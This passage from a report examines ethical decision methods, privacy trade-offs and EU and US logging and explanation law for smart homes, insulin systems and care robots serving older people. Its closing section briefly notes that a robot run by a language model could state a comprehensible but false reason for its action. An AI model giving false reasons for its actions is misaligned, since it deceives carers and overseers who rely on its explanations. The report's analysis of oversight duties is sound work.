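2. It looks for sets of arguments that can stand together. No argument in a set may attack another, and the set must counter every attack from outside. The two largest sets are B with E, and A with C and E.
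3. It compares the values behind the two sets. In the example, legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Under one of the comparison rules, a set is at least as good if it can match each value on the other side with one that ranks as high or higher. B's set contains legality and wins, so the home calls the police.

The explanation follows the same steps. The smart home detected a child smoking marijuana, and two legal norms link that observation to a call to the police. The system rejected A and C because it had accepted B, and rejected D because it had accepted E.

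A parent learns very little from reading that argument A lost because argument B won, since the two attack each other equally and the ranking of values decided between them. If responsibility ranked above legality, the same method would not involve the police. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given and expect certification authorities to supply one, or users to set their own for less critical systems. An honest explanation would therefore begin with the ranking and who chose it.

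The decision also depends on one observation. Without E, nothing counters the teenager's claim of a medical purpose, so B fails and the home does not alert the police. This creates an incentive to have the home monitor the teenager more closely to settle the point. None of the five arguments is for protecting the teenager's own privacy from the camera. The only privacy norm comes from the manufacturer and concerns customers and the police. An assisted person could be left out in the same way if relatives supplied all the household's norms.

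The later version of the method, in Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), *The Jiminy Advisor*, uses a smart speaker that overhears a possible serious danger to society. The household wants the speaker to protect its privacy but also to report such dangers. The manufacturer wants to collect data without permission when there is a danger, and the law requires legal compliance. The method now tries up to four stages:

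1. It considers each party's arguments separately. The parties' conclusions conflict.
2. It puts all the arguments together. Two options remain, either to collect data and report the danger or to protect privacy.
3. It combines the parties' norms into new arguments. The manufacturer's norm that registration in Norway counts as doing business there, together with a legal norm, produces a duty to follow European data protection law. This makes matters worse, leaving three options.
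4. It applies rules about whose norms take priority. When a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer, and when there is a critical danger, the law outranks the household.

The speaker then reports the danger and obeys the law, but refuses to collect data without permission or to protect the household's privacy. The fourth stage decides the outcome, as the ranking of values did in the earlier version. The outcome also depends on which duties the designers declared incompatible. They treated obeying the law and protecting users' privacy as opposites, although the law in the example includes a data protection law.

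Liao and colleagues say they aim only to build a system in which people can state and discuss their norms, not to settle the dilemma. The method is useful for that because a family and an agency could disagree about a written priority rule before an incident, which is harder when the rule is hidden in a program.

### Comparing people's reasons

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) is instead based on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism. In this theory, an action is permissible if it follows principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and many people's weak objections do not add up to a strong one.

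In their example, a home assistant knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is now talking to that person's partner. Each person's concerns are weighted, and a concern counts only if its weight is at least 2. The smoker gives privacy a weight of 3. The partner gives autonomy a weight of 2, because the information would allow a better-informed choice. Privacy is an argument against telling the partner, because the smoker owns the information and has not agreed to share it, while autonomy is an argument for telling, because the partner would receive it. Since 3 is greater than 2, the assistant keeps the secret.

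Suppose the mother gives her visitor's privacy a weight of 3, and her daughter and two sons each give their wish to know a weight of 2. The hub does not tell them, because the method compares each child's weight with hers separately instead of adding the three weights to get 6. This protects one person from a large and worried family better than a majority vote would. If a child's wish also had a weight of 3, the two arguments would defeat each other and the method would produce no verdict, so the designer would have to choose a default.

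The cigarette example leaves out health, and adding the partner's exposure to smoke could change the answer. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that people could manipulate the result by exaggerating their weights. In practice, they expect designers to assign the weights or software to infer them from context. A woman with advanced dementia would need somebody else to supply her weights, and that person should not be the relative who wants the information.

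No one has tried either method in a home with real residents. The contractualist method has a practical advantage for privacy, because it requires checking whose information it is and whether that person agreed. The marijuana example includes neither check for the teenager.

### Safety, dignity and the right to take risks

Carers have good reasons to want more information. If the mother falls at night, an early alert could spare her hours on the floor. An agency can't keep its promise to look after her if it learns of every problem a day late. Monitoring may also let her stay at home. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) cites research in which 90% of older adults strongly preferred to remain in their own homes, and notes that remote relatives often become carers long before professionals do. A woman who refuses every sensor may end up in a care home, where staff see far more of her day.

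A person who knows that others can see her movements may stop doing harmless things that she would have to explain. She may give up a late walk, an extra glass of sherry or a friend her children dislike. Competent adults have the right to take such risks without asking anyone, even if they need help with the front door. She also loses the choice of what to tell people. For example, she can't keep a bad night's sleep to herself if her daughter has already seen it in the log.

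Much of the disagreement is about what a particular report can prevent. A smoke alert warns of a grave danger that the neighbours share, and somebody can act on it at once. A weekly chart of bathroom visits might reveal an illness, but a nurse could use it better than a son. A list of visitors usually prevents nothing. The case for sharing it is stronger if someone has been taking the mother's money, and in that case the family should be able to explain why they want it.

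Consent is rarely a one-time event, according to the paper on aged care homes, because a person's understanding changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. A visitor has not agreed to anything. The mother may be unable to follow an explanation of data retention but still able to say that she does not want a camera in her bedroom.

When the assisted person can no longer decide, somebody has to decide for her, and carers may reasonably give more weight to safety. Her earlier wishes still count, and so does her current behaviour. If she keeps covering or unplugging a sensor, that is evidence that it distresses her. The people deciding should ask whether a less revealing device would do, such as a door alert instead of a camera, and set a date to review the decision. A relative who would find the data reassuring should not be the only person to judge whether she would have accepted the monitoring.

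### Safeguards and what they cost

Access by role gives each reader only the entries their job requires. At present, people in a home mostly share data on an all-or-nothing basis, which easily leads to oversharing, as He, Reitinger and colleagues point out in *Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing in Smart Homes*. For the mother's flat, a finer division might look like this:

| Reader | Normal access | Access in an emergency |
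|---|---|---|
| Mother | All entries, in print or read aloud, and a list of who has read them | The same |
| Daughter | Alerts for serious events, and a monthly list of device faults | Door and movement entries from the last 24 hours |
| Carer on duty | Whether the door is locked, and today's tablets | Door and movement entries from the last 24 hours |
| Technician | Failed commands, battery levels and policy versions | Entries about the fault under repair |

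The drawback is that only the mother can follow a problem from start to finish. The technician sees that the lock worked and the daughter sees an alert, but neither sees that the vacuum set off the hall sensor. Somebody must have the authority to look at all the records together.

Fine-grained controls are also hard to set up. When participants in Zeng and Roesner's study asked for separate location settings for each person, the app needed three options per person for every device, or 168 options for four people and 14 devices. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) proposes reducing this work by predicting a person's answers. Its program finds users who gave similar answers to the same questions, averages their answers to a new question, and turns the result into a rule that permits or forbids the sharing. The paper also cites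 research that condensed over 800 preferences into 17 rules. Predictions could provide sensible starting settings, but they would not show that the mother had consented, because they are based on other people's answers.

Summaries hide exact times and are easier to read. "No unusual door activity this week" reveals much less than a list of openings. But a summary can expose more than the raw data if it states a conclusion that the reader might have missed. The daughter might never have noticed three bathroom entries among several hundred lines, but "your mother slept badly on four nights" tells her about her mother's health. Designers should therefore decide which topics a summary may cover as well as how short it is. Summaries also make faults harder to find.

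Keeping logs for only a short time limits what an abuser, a burglar or a curious relative can find, but it also destroys evidence. A wrong insulin setting may become apparent only after weeks of records, and a door may unlock because of something that happened a month earlier. The hub could delete movement entries after a week and keep records of policy changes and device faults, which reveal much less about the mother, for a year. It should stop deleting entries after an accident.

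A hub can delete old entries without breaking a tamper-evident log if it erases each entry's text but keeps its code, so that a reader can still check the later entries. But short entries are easy to guess. Someone could calculate the code for "front door opened" at every second of the day and look for a match. To prevent this, the hub should add a long random number to each entry before calculating the code, and erase that number along with the text.

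Emergency access lets a reader open restricted entries when waiting would be dangerous. The hub should record who used it and why, as with the emergency flag for hospital records. It should also limit access to entries from the last day or so and inform the mother, or whoever represents her, afterwards. A slow procedure delays a carer who needs to know whether she has left the flat, but if the procedure is too easy, relatives will use it whenever they are curious and the entries will no longer be restricted in practice. A monthly review of every use would show which of these problems is occurring.

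Letting the mother see the log and who has read it makes the arrangement less one-sided. She could get a printed page each month with lines such as "Your daughter looked at the door record on four days." A daughter who knows about that page may look less often, and might hesitate on a night when she should check. A list of watchers would frighten some people with dementia, and a carer might do better to explain in person who reads the log.

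The list of people who have read the log also needs an exception. If a woman checks the log to find out whether her partner has been spying on her, a partner who can see the list will know that she checked. Her own visits should stay off any list that other people can read.

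## What does the law require devices to record and disclose?

The hub in the mother's flat could delete its movement entries after a week, but organisations that make or use assistive devices cannot always choose how long to keep records. Several European Union laws determine which records a device must be able to keep, how long a company must hold them and who can demand to see them. An insulin system, a home hub and a care robot each fall under a different combination of these laws, and American rules differ from the European ones.

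The European timetable changed in the summer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with logging. In early December 2026 the dates are these:

| Law | Main duties for device records | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Limits on personal data, and a right of access | Since 25 May 2018 |
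| Data Act | Access to a product's data for its owner or renter | Since 12 September 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited security flaws; security logs | Reports since 11 September 2026; logs from 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of evidence in court | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Logs of safety-related decisions; a remote supervisor's view | From 20 January 2027 |
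| AI Act, high-risk uses in its Annex III | Logs, human oversight, incident reports | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products under its Annex I | The same | From 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new AI Act dates do not depend on the publication of technical standards and advises companies not to count on another extension.

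### An insulin system

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. The EU's Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. It puts closed-loop systems, which measure a patient and adjust the treatment themselves, in class III, its highest risk class, and requires an independent body to assess them.

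A manufacturer could still argue that its control program is not AI. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act may therefore not cover the original OpenAPS algorithm, which does the same calculations as patients. But the 2026 amendments give assessment bodies a list of AI technologies that includes expert systems, search and optimisation, so a program without machine learning may still count as AI. No company sells the OpenAPS systems that people build for themselves, so it is unclear who would have the manufacturer's duties.

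For a commercial system that does count as AI, the Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the manufacturer, and the deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority:

| Article | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Make the system able to record events automatically | Provider |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions, including how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Provider |
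| 14 | Design the system so that a person can monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider |

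The word "authority" in Article 26 covers the night worker who receives alerts about a door but has no key. It does not help a parent who supervises a child's pump, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use and so the parent is not a deployer. The clinic may be one, since its staff set the glucose target, but the Act does not settle whether a clinic "uses" a device that a child wears at home. If the clinic is not a deployer, only the manufacturer has to keep logs, and Article 19 limits that duty to logs under its control. Such a rule would not have covered the pump histories that Medtronic's users never uploaded.

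Many systems will not have to meet these duties for years. The Act applies to a high-risk system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the amendments apply this test to the model rather than to each unit. A company that sells the first pump of a model in June 2028 can still sell identical pumps in 2031 without meeting Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

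By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must also adopt rules that lift particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection. The logging duty seems a poor candidate for lifting, because the Medical Device Regulation has no general requirement for a device to keep an event log.

The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act therefore requires medical device makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Under Article 26, a hospital or agency that is a deployer must immediately report a serious incident, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to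 Blue Note Logic, which reproduces the text.

### What Article 12 leaves open

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the recorded events must help people identify dangerous situations or substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

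Article 12 sets minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, lists them: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. Insulin systems have no such list, so a manufacturer could argue that "03:00, rate set to 1.8" is a sufficient entry, although it omits the glucose reading and the parents' limit that reduced the dose. Article 12 also does not specify a file format, how often to record, or whether the log must be tamper-evident, and it gives the assisted person no right to read the log.

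Technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. According to VDE's outline of the drafts, routine operation, automatic checks and human intervention all trigger log entries. The entries cover error codes, error severity, failed operations and recovery attempts, along with the time, the component and, where privacy permits, the user. The international draft offers a sample data structure but does not prescribe a fixed one.

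These contents help explain breakdowns more than they help explain bad policies. When the vacuum set off the hall sensor and the front door unlocked, no component made an error, so even a log with excellent error codes could have left out the presence flag. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes the international standard as designed for use with a risk management system, so what a log includes will depend heavily on whether the manufacturer foresaw the danger in its own analysis.

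Both standards were still under development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that the European standard had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, 14 months before the logging duty starts to apply to medical devices.

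According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a European standard and then submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers that follow the standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act only after this step, not as soon as the standard is published.

### The American rule for the same device

The United States is more specific about insulin. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a device category for dosing programs that work with other companies' sensors and pumps. It requires such a program to store, at a minimum:

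- the commands it issues and the confirmations it receives
- its own malfunctions and those that connected devices report to it
- alarms and alerts, and whether anyone acknowledged them
- connections made and lost.

A matching rule for pumps also requires a record of all drug delivery. Together, these rules would let an investigator distinguish a dose that the program ordered from one that the pump reported delivering. They do not expressly require a record of the glucose reading, the active insulin or the calculation, so a device could comply even if its records could not show why the program ordered a dose. The records must remain accessible for "an adequate period", but the rules do not specify a number of months. Systems outside these categories follow the conditions of their own approvals.

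Medical device manufacturers in the United States generally have 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. Families may report to the FDA but are not required to.

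### A home hub

An ordinary hub is not high-risk under the AI Act, and the 2026 amendments make this clearer. AI that serves only convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A product that needs an independent assessment only because of its radio signals does not meet the second condition for being high-risk. The mother's hub could endanger her by locking or unlocking the door at the wrong time, but no product law in Annex I is likely to require an independent safety assessment of it.

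A care agency could change this by repurposing the hub's AI in a way that made it high-risk. The agency would then become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original manufacturer would have to supply documentation and disclose the known ways the system fails, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of sale may be enough to release the manufacturer from these obligations.

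The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, applies more directly to the hub. From 11 December 2027, products must record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data, services or functions and changes to them. The agency's edit to the fire rule would probably count as a change. An automatic unlocking is less certain to count, because the log is meant for security and the hub was following its own rules. The Act exempts medical devices, so this duty does not apply to the insulin system.

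The user can opt out of the security log, which protects people who do not want the hub to keep a history of the household. But in most homes, whoever holds the owner account would make that choice for everyone, and an abusive partner could use the opt-out to avoid leaving evidence.

The Act's reporting duty already applies. If attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in the hub, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users.

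The family can use two laws to get data out of the hub. The Data Act entitles the "user" of a connected product to the data that the manufacturer can readily obtain. The manufacturer must provide this data free of charge, in a machine-readable format and, where feasible, continuously and in real time. Before selling or renting out a product, a company must also disclose whether the product stores data on the device or on a remote server, and for how long. A buyer could therefore learn in advance that a hub keeps its door history for only two weeks.

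"User" here means the person or organisation that owns or rents the product. If the agency owns the hub, the agency has this right and the mother does not, although it needs a legal basis under the GDPR to receive data about her. The Data Act does not oblige a manufacturer to create records. Its preamble also excludes information that complex proprietary software has inferred from the data, so a manufacturer might hand over the motion readings but withhold the label "asleep" that made the hub turn out the lights.

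The mother has her own right of access under the GDPR because the entries are about her. The agency or manufacturer must give her a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so her daughter probably has no such duty if she runs the hub privately.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, that the right of access also lets a person find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted his data. The person can learn the employees' names only if he needs them to exercise his rights, and even then the court requires the employees' own rights to be considered. The mother could therefore ask the agency on which days its staff opened her door record, but usually not which carer did so.

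### A care robot

A care robot's legal category depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. If the maker sells it to monitor a disease or compensate for a disability, it is a medical device. The AI Act's logging duties then apply if its class requires an independent assessment, which the lowest class generally does not. A robot that fetches and carries is more likely to be a machine under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. That regulation excludes many household appliances for domestic use, including ordinary robot vacuums. Makers of domestic care robots will have to work out whether this exclusion covers their products.

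Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, how providers retain logs, information, human oversight and incident reporting.

Article 26 is not on the list. If an agency's robot is a high-risk medical device, the agency will have to keep the robot's logs for six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The agency will have neither duty under these provisions for a similar robot that is a machine, even if the staff and the risk to residents are identical.

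AI that infers a resident's emotions from her face or voice falls under Annex III, which lists emotion recognition. An agency that used such AI would normally have a deployer's duties from 2 December 2027, whatever kind of product contained it.

The Machinery Regulation also sets logging rules, which apply from 20 January 2027. Every control system must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software installed after sale, and this log must remain available for five years after each installation. A stricter rule covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", mainly those that use machine learning. Where software performs a safety function in these systems, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for one year.

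This comes closer to a decision record than anything in Article 12, because it covers the decision process as well as events. But both logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation, so a family cannot use this rule to see them. The one-year rule also covers only safety-related decisions, so the log might not include the robot's choice to enter the mother's bedroom at three in the morning.

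The regulation also describes a supervisor, the person responsible for watching an autonomous mobile machine from a distance. Where a supervisory function is relevant, that function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and warn of present or impending danger. In the Italian and Spanish study, residents often had to ring the staff themselves about a stuck robot. Under this requirement, the robot would have to alert the supervisor if the situation was dangerous.

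The supervisor may only start or stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the area, directly or through a camera. In a bedroom or bathroom, that could mean a live picture of the resident. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active. This rule suits a driverless warehouse vehicle, which is safest when it stands still, but it suits Rose's robot badly because a robot that shuts down whenever it loses its connection cannot help someone who falls.

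### Keeping records and deleting them

The GDPR allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. Health data, such as glucose readings, has extra protection. The laws on devices push the other way, with very different periods:

| Record | How long to keep it | Built-in limit |
|---|---|---|
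| Logs of a high-risk AI system | At least six months | Other laws, especially on data protection, may provide otherwise |
| A learning machine's safety-related decisions | One year after collection | Only for a national authority's check |
| Interventions and safety software versions | Five years after each installation | Only for a national authority's check |
| A hub's security log | No period set | The user may opt out |
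| Evidence for an injury claim | No period set | A court decides what the parties must disclose |

The AI Act seems to resolve the conflict by deferring to data protection law. Its six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, in particular data protection law, according to the text of Article 26 that activeMind.legal reproduces. The amendments also confirm that the Act does not generally alter the GDPR. But the GDPR sets no retention period in months, so it rarely "provides otherwise" in a way a care manager could look up. The GDPR does allow an agency to hold personal data to meet a legal obligation. An agency that must keep a log for six months can therefore usually do so lawfully, but it needs a separate reason to keep the log longer.

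The harder conflict is over what to log. Article 12 does not specify the fields, so the GDPR's necessity requirement has the most effect here. To show why the door unlocked, the hub needs to record the rule, its version and that the presence condition was true, but it may not need the route the mother's phone took that morning. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products, in the same list, to record security-relevant activity and to process only the data they need. The draft logging standards are similar. In VDE's outline, only logs required by regulation or other law go into long-term storage, and outside recipients must be able to protect logs and delete them when they are no longer needed.

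### When the manufacturer has the evidence

Suppose the front door unlocks by itself one night and the mother wanders out, falls and breaks her hip. Only the manufacturer can read the hub's full log. Under the old European rules, she would have to prove that the hub was defective even though the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. The revised Product Liability Directive changes this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product.

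A claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with trade secrets protected. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would have helped the Canadian engineers who received pump logs in code. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut this presumption, and the mother still has to prove her injury.

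The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without the logging functions the law requires. Once the AI Act and Machinery Regulation duties apply, a missing log could therefore help the injured person, where before it would usually have helped the manufacturer.

The company can also ask the court to order the mother to disclose relevant evidence, such as the nightly reports on her daughter's phone. The directive covers only defective products. If the hub worked properly but the agency had carelessly written a dangerous rule, the claim against the agency would normally fall under national negligence law, without these presumptions.

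The time limits for keeping logs and for suing are poorly matched. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims can arise until ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. But a company's other duties may allow it to delete a log after six months. If it does, the log is no longer "at its disposal" when a claim arrives, and it is hard to argue that the company withheld evidence.

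The GDPR offers a partial remedy. A person can require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim. Only the person the data describes has this right, so the mother or her legal representative has to make the request, preferably within days of the accident. The directive and the Machinery Regulation do not settle whether a court can order disclosure of a safety log that exists "exclusively" for a national authority. Manufacturers will probably argue that it cannot.

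### Logging without explaining

Most of these duties produce records, but few oblige anyone to explain why a device acted as it did. Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, which helps a nurse but not a parent who doesn't count as a deployer. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them, but it covers only uses in Annex III, such as decisions about public benefits. A woman could therefore have a right to know why software helped to refuse her a care allowance, but not why a device gave her the insulin dose that put her in hospital. IEEE 7001 includes a "why did you just do that?" function, but the standard is voluntary.

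The GDPR's right of access includes meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to the case of an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that the company that ran the check had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how far different data would have led to a different result. It is much less clear than with credit whether a device makes this kind of decision when it gives a dose of insulin or locks a door.

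The Machinery Regulation contains the clearest duty to explain. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". A care robot might have to announce, "I am going to the bedroom because the bed sensor reports an empty bed." The duty covers only what the robot is about to do, so it doesn't entitle the daughter to an explanation the next morning. It also doesn't expressly require the stated reason to be the one that determined the action. A robot run by a language model could give a comprehensible but false reason. The court's test for automated decisions, by contrast, requires an explanation of the procedure that the company actually applied.
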